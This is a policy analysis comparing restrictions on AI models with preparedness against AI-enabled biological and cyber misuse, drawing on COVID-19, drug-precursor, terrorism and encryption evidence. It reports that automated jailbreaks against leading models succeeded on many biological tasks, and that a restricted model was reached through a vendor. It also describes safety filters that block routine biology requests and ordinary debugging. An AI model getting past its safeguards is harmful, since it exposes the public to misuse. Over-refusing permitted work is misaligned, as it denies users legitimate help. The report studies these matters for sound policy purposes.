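Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, fitted a model of COVID-19 transmission to American counties and simulated the control measures of March 2020 starting a week earlier. In the simulation, about 32,000 fewer people died by 3 May, roughly half of the total to that date.

The calculation assumes that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when the danger was less visible. It also stops in early May, so some of the deaths it counts as avoided might only have been delayed. And it estimates the effect of earlier action rather than earlier detection. American officials had known about the virus for weeks before most states closed anything, so better detection would have saved few lives in March 2020 unless it had also led someone to act sooner. The BioWatch programme's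 false alarms suggest that officials easily learn to wait before responding to a warning.

### Respirators and other physical barriers

A good respirator filters particles from the air whether they carry influenza, smallpox or something new, so it is useful in the first weeks, when laboratories may still be identifying the pathogen. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) look for measures of this kind in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*. Respirators protect people only if they have them before they are exposed, the respirators fit, and they keep them on. Hospital staff and power-station operators therefore need a stockpile close to where they work and some practice in wearing them.

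Filters are easy to test in a laboratory, and an N95 respirator has to stop at least 95% of test particles to meet the American standard. Outside the laboratory, people's behaviour matters more. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Abaluck and colleagues ran a randomised trial across about 600 villages in Bangladesh, giving some villages free masks and encouragement to wear them. In those villages, mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%.

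That effect is small, but most people still wore no mask after the campaign, and the masks were cloth or surgical. People facing a deadlier disease might cooperate more, and respirators filter better. Even so, if each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a population has to prevent two-thirds of infections before an epidemic starts to shrink. Respirators alone are unlikely to do that for a whole country. They could more plausibly keep essential workers healthy enough to run hospitals, water plants and the power grid.

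### Vaccines within 100 days

Stockpiled drugs and vaccines can help at once if they work against the pathogen. For a new pathogen, scientists have to design a vaccine, test it and make it in quantity. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to reduce that to 100 days.

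Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled vaccination starting in the spring of 2020 instead of December. They estimated that this would have averted about 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 11 million with more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems as well.

This is, on paper, the largest benefit of any defence in this sequence, but it depends on a vaccine that works about as well as the COVID-19 vaccines did. Researchers had not developed one that effective for HIV after four decades of trying. The 100 days also cover only development and initial production, after which billions of doses still have to reach people.

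Speed of spread matters as much as speed of development. Suppose officials discover an outbreak when 100 people are infected.

| Time for infections to double | Doublings in 100 days | Infections when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | About 100 million |
| 10 days | 10 | About 100,000 |
| 20 days | 5 | 3,200 |

The numbers are simple arithmetic and don't account for how a real epidemic slows as people change their behaviour or become immune. They still show why a fast vaccine helps little unless something slows the spread in the meantime. Respirators, contact tracing and quarantine could matter mainly by keeping an outbreak small until the vaccine arrives, and a study that tested each measure alone would not measure this benefit.

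### Did prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

COVID-19 was a rare chance to check whether preparedness, as experts had measured it, saved lives. In 2019 the first Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then suffered many deaths, and many commentators concluded that the scores were worthless.

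Two countries are too small a sample to prove much, but a study of 177 countries seemed to support the critics. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for factors such as age. Trust was a better predictor, and countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

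By contrast, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) found that, after adjusting for age, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. It used excess deaths because countries with weak health systems tend to record fewer of their COVID-19 deaths, and it adjusted for age because rich, high-scoring countries have older populations. Several of the researchers worked for organisations behind the index, which is a reason to want an independent check.

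The two studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A country might fail to limit infections and still keep more of its patients alive. Excess deaths seem the better measure for catastrophic misuse, since they don't depend on how well a country counts cases. But even after adjustment, a correlation across countries can't separate the effect of preparedness from that of wealth or competent government. Neither study tests preparedness measures individually, so a government can't use either to estimate how many lives another stockpile would save.

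Preparedness scores mostly describe capacity, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff. The American record suggests that a country can have this capacity and still fail to use it. If trust affects whether people follow advice or accept a vaccine, some of the most valuable preparation may fall outside health budgets, though nobody knows how to build trust quickly.

### How an attack might differ from a natural epidemic

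All this evidence comes from a virus that nobody is known to have released on purpose. A natural epidemic often starts with a few cases in one place, but an attacker might infect many people before anyone notices. If infections double every five days, starting with 100 infections instead of one puts the epidemic about 33 days ahead. Detecting it ten days sooner would recover less than a third of that time.

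An attacker might also choose or alter a pathogen to get past the defences. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that adversaries can now use computers to design threats that evade surveillance built for natural pathogens and defeat stockpiled treatments. If so, the same defences would work less well against such an attack than they did against COVID-19.

The bioengineering researcher in the same journal is less alarmed. AI tools can already help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, such as drug resistance, but they can't yet invent a virus from nothing. When a Stanford team used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, only about 5% of the designs were viable, and all of those closely resembled a known virus. The work also needed trained laboratory workers, which fits the small effect of AI in the Active Site trial. The researcher concludes that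 near-term defence depends mainly on being able to counter known viruses.

These two positions imply different spending priorities. If attackers can tailor a pathogen, a stockpile of one drug is a poor investment, and governments should fund defences that work without knowing the pathogen in advance, such as respirators, metagenomic sequencing and the capacity to make new vaccines. If attackers are mostly limited to known viruses, existing drugs and vaccines remain valuable. The Stanford result supports the second view for now, but it covers only viruses that infect bacteria and one generation of tools. General defences are useful either way, so they are the safer purchase for a government that can't tell which view is right.

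### Finding the culprit

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. It comes too late to protect the first victims, but it could prevent a second attack. The prospect of attribution could also discourage the first attack, but only if potential attackers believe that investigators would find them and that punishment would follow.

The best-known attempt to trace a biological attack is not encouraging. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation named the army scientist Bruce Ivins as a suspect only in 2008, after his death. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from. Genetic methods have improved greatly since then. But the 2001 attack was open and investigators had the letters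 to examine, whereas a covert release might at first look like a natural outbreak.

A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026) reports that experts widely expect biological weapons to be used covertly, which makes timely detection and attribution central to deterrence. According to the summary, the technologies needed for this are largely available, but nobody has combined them into one system. Companies could supply some of the evidence, since their records of DNA orders and conversations with AI models might link a pathogen to a purchaser. This is one argument for requiring suppliers to keep records.

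Several institutions want to build a strategy around deterring biological attacks. Yassif, Korol and Kane, in an article reprinted by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argue that transparency, better attribution and clearer accountability could influence a state's decision about whether to pursue biological weapons. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* makes a related argument that a country able to contain an outbreak is a less attractive target.

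Neither effect has been measured, and it is hard to see how either could be, since a deterred attack leaves no trace. The argument is strongest for states, which have territory and leaders to lose. A person who expects to die in the attack, or who wants the credit, has much less reason to fear identification. A mistaken attribution could also start a war, so a government under pressure to respond quickly may need better evidence than one that can wait.

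### RAND's nine measures

RAND's August 2026 strategy combines these defences with controls on AI, in nine measures grouped by what they are meant to do.

| Purpose | Measures | Attackers most likely to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
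| Restrict materials | One, wider screening of products and customers | The same |
| Deter | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Well-funded groups and states |
| Detect misuse | Two: monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Those who get around the restrictions |

Four of the nine therefore work by denying something to the attacker, and RAND expects them to do little against a determined state. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), lead author Steph Guerra says that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but won't slow a sophisticated state programme, whereas early detection and attribution might slow one.

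The two detection measures depend on combining information from different companies. An attacker might question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy equipment from separate vendors. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only someone with all the records would see a pattern, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Pooling those records would extend the information sharing Hersman proposes for AI companies to DNA suppliers and equipment vendors. RAND adds that several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

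RAND's team relied on judgement to match measures to attackers. They assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, then considered where each measure would make progress harder. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but RAND's summary gives no measured effect for any of the nine measures. Guerra herself says the risk is very hard to test from end to end. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a separate workshop of 15 experts, held in May 2026 partly to decide how to gauge the success of such measures.

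The scale of the imagined attack also affects which measures look best. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Guerra says the strategy is aimed at events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. That implies at least 70 million deaths, while Righetti's central estimate for a successful attack is 2.5 million. A hospital system that could halve the deaths in an epidemic of the size Righetti estimates might collapse in one as large as RAND considers.

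RAND also analyses only the steps before an attack, and it counts outbreak response as a deterrent. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) highlights this choice because most people think of public health as what follows an outbreak. RAND's approach therefore counts the attacks that response discourages but not the people it saves when deterrence fails. If nothing could deter a lone attacker, rapid response would look useless in RAND's scheme, even though vaccines and respirators would protect people from that attacker just as well as from a state.

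## What happened in other fields that restricted a tool or prepared for its misuse?

Researchers in other fields have decades of evidence on how people respond when authorities block them. They have compared hijackings, thefts and drug prices before and after a restriction, which nobody can yet do for AI-enabled catastrophes. Few of these cases closely match a release control. Passenger screening protects a target and chemical controls limit a material, so both are more like DNA-order screening than withholding a model. But displacement, where people switch to another target or method, can weaken any of these measures, and the older cases give some idea of when it happens and how long it takes.

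### Metal detectors at airports

American airports introduced metal detectors and wider passenger screening in the early 1970s, after a series of hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined this and five other policies using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modelled the types of attack together to see whether a fall in one came with a rise in another. The detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold people inside, increased. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

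In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares a terrorist group to a business with limited resources. He explains that if one type of attack requires more resources than before, the group moves to similar types.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention research, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. The security measures were associated with an average of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The effect on the total number of attacks was not statistically significant.

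These figures are weak evidence that every prevented hijacking led to another attack. Other kinds of terrorism may have been increasing anyway. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so one unusual wave of violence could have affected them all. The risks hijackers faced also changed in other ways at about the same time. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) reports that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Some of the fall in hijackings may therefore have had little to do with metal detectors.

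Counting attacks also ignores how harmful each one is. Sandler concluded that when attackers turned from fortified buildings to people, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater, according to NSF, the US government's science funding agency. With catastrophic misuse, switching could instead reduce the harm, because a group that can't make a virus and turns to explosives would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic would. A government trying to prevent epidemics could reasonably call that a success even though the group still carried out an attack, as long as the group didn't find another way to make the virus or another weapon as deadly.

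Terrorism researchers have produced little evidence on preparedness for a biological attack. Lum and colleagues searched more than 20,000 publications and found only seven sound evaluations of counterterrorism measures. None tested gas masks or emergency planning for bioterrorism.

### Displacement in ordinary crime

The evidence on ordinary crime is much larger and more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or riskier in a particular situation, such as better locks or lighting. Many of the evaluations looked for displacement in several ways. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that researchers observed displacement in 26% of 572 checks and a spillover benefit in 27%, meaning that crime also fell among places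 or targets the measure did not cover.

The 26% is a share of checks, so it can't be used as the displacement rate in the earlier formula, which is a share of blocked attackers. A check counted as displacement whether a few offenders had moved or most of them had. The reviewers also recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends in an appendix that the results be used as a general guide. In the thirteen evaluations that allowed a comparison of sizes, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was smaller on average than the reduction in the target area.

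Most checks for displacement looked for crime moving to another place. The closest equivalent to switching AI models is probably tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by another method. Researchers checked for that only 49 times and found it 11 times (22%).

Later reviews mostly agree. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that concentrating police on particular areas was more likely to benefit the surrounding areas than to push crime into them, though its statistical analysis could include only 16 studies. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) pooled 20 studies of measures covering larger areas. It found that crime fell significantly where the measures applied, and it found no significant overall displacement or spillover benefits.

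All these reviews can miss some offenders, such as those who move to a district that shares no data or take up internet fraud, which is harder to detect. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, notes that few evaluations focus on unintended effects. AI companies can likewise lose track of users who switch to a model on their own computer.

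Terrorists seemed to switch much more than ordinary offenders. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's explanation is that whether offenders switch depends on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives and whether other opportunities are close at hand. Many offenders act because a crime is easy. When Sweden introduced new identity checks for cheques, cheque fraud fell greatly and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes. Career criminals are more likely to look for new targets or learn new skills, though this takes them time.

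An untrained group that wants to start an epidemic is highly motivated but knows little about the alternatives, so these factors conflict. The crime reviews are therefore a better guide to curious or opportunistic users of AI than to the people most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

The best-measured supply restriction comes from the drug trade. In mid-1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors, the chemicals that become part of the drug. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines the effects of the shutdown.

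| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | About 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | About 18 months |
| Felony arrests for the drug | Fell 50% | About 18 months |

The effects were large, but the market adapted. If hospital admissions recovered at a steady rate over the 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Because the shutdown was sudden and large, its effects are easier to identify than those of a gradual policy would be.

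Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions to regulate drug precursors, mostly in the United States. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The ineffective ones typically targeted chemicals that producers didn't use, affected only small producers, or left other sources available.

The effects typically lasted four months to two years for methamphetamine and two to five years for heroin. A 1989 rule on potassium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, disrupted the American supply of the drug for one to two years. Production and export of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, grew rapidly in the early 2000s. When the United States regulated that too, in 2006, cocaine prices doubled and the share of people who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no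 recovery for at least five years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the methamphetamine market recovers sooner because producers can change recipes and move their operations more easily.

The cocaine result needs checking. One team, led by James Cunningham, did most of the research that found the longest-lasting effects, and another researcher called some of the findings "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". The world's cocaine comes from South America, so if the 2006 rule cut production, other countries should have had shortages at the same time. Giommoni and colleagues want researchers to test whether they did.

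The methamphetamine record also shows that a temporary restriction can be worth repeating. In California, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 35%, 48% and 53% after the federal chemical rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997, respectively. A 1996 rule had no such effect, possibly because large producers rarely used the products it covered. This gives some support to delaying each new generation of AI models, although the chemical rules became stricter over time, whereas withholding each new model only restarts the same delay.

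### When other suppliers take over

Starting in 2004, American states limited pharmacy sales of cold medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors. States acted at different times, so researchers could compare those with the limits to those still without them. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. It found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine.

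A study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues include in their review, explains why. The rules more than doubled the cost of producing the drug in the United States, but Mexican producers increased their exports, which reduced the effect on prices by 62% to 83%. If displacement were that high in the invented example, the release control that blocks 80% of AI-assisted attackers would cut harm by 8% to 18%, compared with 30% for the better response. The price of a drug is very different from the number of attacks, so the calculation only illustrates how much an unrestricted source of supply can matter.

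Precursor controls are especially easy to get around when only one country tightens them. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) examines a precursor rule in the Czech Republic, where most methamphetamine producers had been small. After the rule, arrests and poisonings did not fall, and organised and foreign groups became more involved. Producers could obtain precursors from neighbouring countries that had not tightened their rules. Similarly, a user refused by one AI company may find a competitor with weaker safeguards.

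The pharmacy rules largely failed as drug policy, because customers still wanted the drug and Mexican producers replaced the small American laboratories. But the rules reduced the number of laboratories that police found by 47% in Oregon and 63% in Mississippi, and a similar result might count as a success against catastrophic misuse. There, a government would want to reduce something close to the number of small groups able to continue. If a would-be attacker gives up for lack of an ingredient, there are no waiting customers to draw in a replacement. This is an argument for screening DNA orders, which limits what a small group can make. It supports release controls less, because AI help does have suppliers who respond to demand, including open-weight developers and resellers of stolen access.

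Controls on the ingredients of homemade explosives would be a closer test, since they target would-be attackers rather than drug producers. The European Union restricts sales of several explosives precursors to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. No known evaluation has measured whether these rules prevent bombings. A buyer can get around such rules with a cover story. Before his 2011 attack in Norway, Anders Breivik set up a farm business that gave him a plausible reason to buy the fertiliser he used in his bomb. Vetted access to AI models would have to guard against similar cover stories.

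Drug producers now also use "designer precursors", chemicals made specifically to get around the lists of controlled substances. DNA screening has the same problem with sequences redesigned by AI. Most of the interventions in the review date from before 2010, so the review can't show whether precursor rules still work against designer precursors, and none of its studies covers fentanyl.

### Encryption and hacking software

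Software is a closer match for an AI model's weights than chemicals are, because it can be copied rather than having to be made and transported. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, on the grounds that it would help criminals communicate in secret. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recount that the government also proposed requiring a way for officials to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

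In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, says the controls "primarily delayed defenders". She offers no data, and her company has an interest in wide access to cyber-capable AI models. Later events support part of her claim. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could force a visitor's connection to use it. The policy was still putting ordinary users at risk some 15 years after the government had largely abandoned it.

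It is much harder to tell how much the controls delayed criminals or foreign governments. Anyone who knew where to look could get strong encryption abroad. But people who relied on the encryption built into their exported browser had the weak version, and they must have included some criminals. No known study measures how many.

Encryption is also an imperfect comparison because its main use is protective, whereas the concern with an AI model is that it might help someone build a weapon. An encryption algorithm short enough to print on a T-shirt is far easier to reproduce than a model that takes enormous computing power to train. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to hosted models whose weights remain secret. It applies better to open-weight models, which people can copy as freely as they copied encryption programs.

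Governments later tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 the members exempted work on reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The dispute shows that a rule aimed at attackers can also restrict defenders, but nobody seems to have measured how much this one hindered either group.

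Kapoor and Narayanan cite computer security as a field that prepared for misuse without restricting its tools. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download many of them. Defenders used them too, while also improving patching and paying people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early period was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Their account is plausible, but without a comparison group, nobody knows how much damage restricting the tools would have prevented or how much it would have slowed defenders.

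### Police seizures of online criminal services

Police action against online services gives the most precise measurements of how quickly substitutes appear. In December 2022, police in several countries began seizing the websites of "booters", which let customers pay to knock a website or an online gamer offline. A team led by Anh Vu at the University of Cambridge found that more than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but the new versions attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The team also found that the volume of these attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, and that a second wave of seizures had little effect.

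Substitutes were therefore available almost immediately, but customers took weeks to return to their old level of use because they had to find a new site and decide whether to trust it. Blocked users of AI may face a similar delay, especially if they depend on a reseller. Six weeks is a long time for someone who wants to disrupt a game that evening, but a group with a year-long project could spend that time looking for another model and still carry on.

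### What makes a restriction last

The table sets some of these cases beside AI models and synthetic DNA.

| What the authorities or companies restrict | Physical scarcity | Number of suppliers | Substitutes | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium permanganate for cocaine, 2006 | Yes | Not reported | Few | At least five years |
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Yes | Two provided over half | Other recipes and sources | 4 to 18 months |
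| Booters | No | Many | Nearly identical services | About six weeks |
| Encryption software | No | Many, including foreign ones | Equally good | Not measured |
| Leading hosted AI models | Only in the chips that train and run them | Few | Weaker at first, but improving within months | Unknown |
| Open-weight AI models | Only in the hardware that runs them | Anyone with a copy | The same model | No control after release |
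| Synthetic DNA | Yes | One industry group has about 80% of capacity | Suppliers that don't screen, or making it in-house | Unknown |

Restrictions seem to last longest when people need something scarce and have no good substitute. Physical scarcity isn't enough by itself. All 37 interventions in the review by Giommoni and colleagues targeted physical chemicals, and 23 did not work. The small number of suppliers helped the government act quickly in 1995, but prices returned to their earlier level within four months because other suppliers could replace the ones it had closed. The quality of substitutes therefore looks like the best predictor of how long a restriction lasts, but this pattern comes from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways.

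Limits on nuclear weapons are the usual example of a restriction that lasted. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to bomb-makers' need for enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to replace. Even so, enforcement has taken international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Training a leading model does require large numbers of scarce chips, so governments may be able to limit who develops one. But once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

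Leading hosted models are more like the methamphetamine precursors of 1995 than like uranium. A few companies supply them, so a restriction can take effect quickly, and nothing else is as good until other developers catch up. Synthetic DNA has more of the features that make a restriction last, if governments extend the restriction to suppliers who don't yet screen orders.

Governments can change how many suppliers a rule covers. Giommoni and colleagues recommend coordinating precursor rules across countries so that producers can't buy from a neighbouring country instead. A common rule on safeguards could similarly prevent users of hosted AI models from switching to a provider in a country with weaker rules, though it wouldn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

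## Do the two compete, or does each need the other?

Hardly anyone who writes about AI misuse wants only release controls or only preparedness. The disagreement is mostly about how long controls can remain effective and how much defenders can finish before the controls fail.

### The case for denying access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. Developers would protect model weights from theft, avoid publishing the riskiest ones and build safeguards into the models they offer the public. Verified researchers, such as virologists, would still get access.

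The proposal rests on the claim that attackers have an advantage that defenders can't easily remove. A new virus can spread long before anyone develops a cure. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be defended, but power stations and water plants may run unpatched software for years, because they can't stop for an update or because the software's maker has gone out of business. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

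Defence is slow, as Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws and the wait for COVID-19 vaccines both showed. Some attacks might also move too quickly for any response, since a fast-spreading epidemic could infect millions of people before even a 100-day vaccine was ready. This is a reason to combine response with other measures, such as DNA screening, which acts before an attack, and respirators, which work against a virus that nobody can treat.

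Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while a defender has to fix every flaw. This fairly describes computer security, but biology is closer to the reverse. The attacker has to obtain materials, grow the virus and release it, and a defender who blocks any one of those steps may stop the attack.

The evidence for the controls they propose is weaker. They describe model safeguards as fairly robust, citing systems that withstood tens of thousands of bypass attempts. But the Shanghai laboratory's more recent automated attacks succeeded on more than a quarter of biological tasks against each of two leading models. Chip tracking does little about model weights that people have already copied.

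The best argument for release controls is that a developer can't take back a dangerous model once its weights are published, whereas a government that prepares too little this year can spend more next year. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It may be too late for that limit. OpenAI's o3 matched leading virologists on a troubleshooting test in April 2025, and even if open-weight models were a year behind, they would have caught up by spring 2026. An agreement could still cover more dangerous abilities, such as identifying new viruses that could cause a pandemic.

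Anderljung and Hazell, by contrast, would rather reduce or respond to harm than restrict AI where possible, because restrictions at an early stage tend to block more legitimate work. They call this the "misuse-use tradeoff". In their view, restrictions are most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is very large, other measures are not enough on their own, and the restriction can target misuse without blocking much else.

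An engineered epidemic clearly meets the condition about harm. It probably also meets the condition about other measures, because some DNA suppliers don't screen orders and nobody has measured how well a response would work against a deliberate outbreak. But many current controls are poorly targeted. Filters block routine biology requests, and Anthropic's newer classifier interferes with ordinary debugging. The three conditions therefore support withholding a few specific biological capabilities more than they support broad filters. They give less support to restricting hacking skills, because defenders need the same skills to find and fix flaws.

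### The case for building defences first

Toner points out that building the most advanced AI costs more each year, while matching any given level of capability quickly gets cheaper. Catastrophic misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus, so a control has to restrict a capability that keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

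The measured lag of open-weight models supports the premise that capabilities spread quickly. One reply is that a lasting lead would still be valuable, because defenders could use the newest models against attackers who have only older ones. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, as part of a wider effort. Project Glasswing supports that caution, because a better model found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

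In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a policy of denial is brittle because one technical advance that made training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage would then be worse if society had neglected its other defences. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that they propose several layers of control. Those layers help against theft and jailbreaks, but they would all fail if a capable developer anywhere published equivalent weights. Controls can also be bypassed through third parties. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through one of the company's vendors.

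Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about where restriction leads. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for that harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues give a partial answer. They name a threshold for withholding weights, and they would rather make developers liable for harm than require a government licence.

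Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree with the usual reply to their argument, that resilience depends on many competent institutions. They describe a US government slowed by decades of procedures and veto points. COVID-19 showed that even a country with the world's highest preparedness score can respond badly. However, a government that struggles to organise defences may also run release controls badly, as the brief suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 suggests.

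Depending on many institutions also has an advantage, because each can do some good on its own. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments can contribute to resilience without waiting for national policy. A hospital that secures its own systems protects its patients even if the next hospital does nothing. DNA screening lacks this advantage, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

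### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept short-term controls. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while and releasing open equivalents later. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) strongly attacks access restrictions but allows that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos. On the side of controls, Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and want governments to use the time it provides to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure.

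Bernardi and colleagues expect the balance to shift away from restrictions, because these become less feasible as smaller groups become able to train advanced models. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating preparedness as a replacement for controls, because preparation is easier while threats are still limited.

The two sides differ most over what to do if a capability is about to spread and no defence is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably try to keep restricting it. Toner thinks long-term restriction would become both invasive and ineffective, but she doesn't claim her own approach would certainly work. She expects that AI-aided attacks could still cause huge damage if AI progress is very fast or adaptation proves too hard.

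### Can defenders finish in time?

If the first warning is a closed model that already has the capability, the adaptation buffer is roughly the open-weight lag. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, puts this lag at three to 12 months depending on the capability, and estimates for recent models are mostly between four and seven months. The table compares two buffers with the time various tasks take.

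| Task begun when the capability appears | Time needed | Done in 4 months? | Done in 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious software flaw | About two weeks, on Anthropic's probably optimistic average | Yes | Yes |
| Patching the backlog of flaws Anthropic has reported | About three and a half years at the recent rate | No | No |
| Securing a developer's weights against criminals and insiders | 6 to 12 months | No | Barely |
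| Replacing the US framework for DNA screening | Apparently unfinished after 14 months | No | No |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | 11 months at the record pace | No | Barely, if scientists already have the virus |

Defenders can patch one flaw well within the buffer, although users still have to install the patch. They can't clear the whole backlog in that time, so they have to choose which flaws to fix first. A screening law seems to take longer than even the longest estimate of the lag.

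The vaccine figure has to be read differently, because scientists usually can't start on a vaccine until they know which virus they face. During the buffer, a government can instead build the capacity to respond, such as factories and plans for quick clinical trials, but this may take years. The goal of a vaccine within 100 days is shorter than a four-month buffer, but meeting it depends on having that capacity before the outbreak begins.

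Slow projects therefore have to start before a closed model has the dangerous capability. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with better forecasting as well as limited delays in release. With a year's warning, a lag of four to 12 months becomes a buffer of 16 to 24 months, which might be long enough for a screening rule. A Lawfare article suggests that the US government use the time before the next such model to hire technical staff and standardise how it evaluates open models.

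A warning helps only if someone acts on it. In 2025 Toner judged that models were already close enough to helping novices create known pathogens that work on defences should begin. More than a year later, campaigners in the United States were still asking for a law on DNA screening. The warning may have been early, since AI gave novices no significant help with the core tasks in the Active Site trial, but that should have left more time to act.

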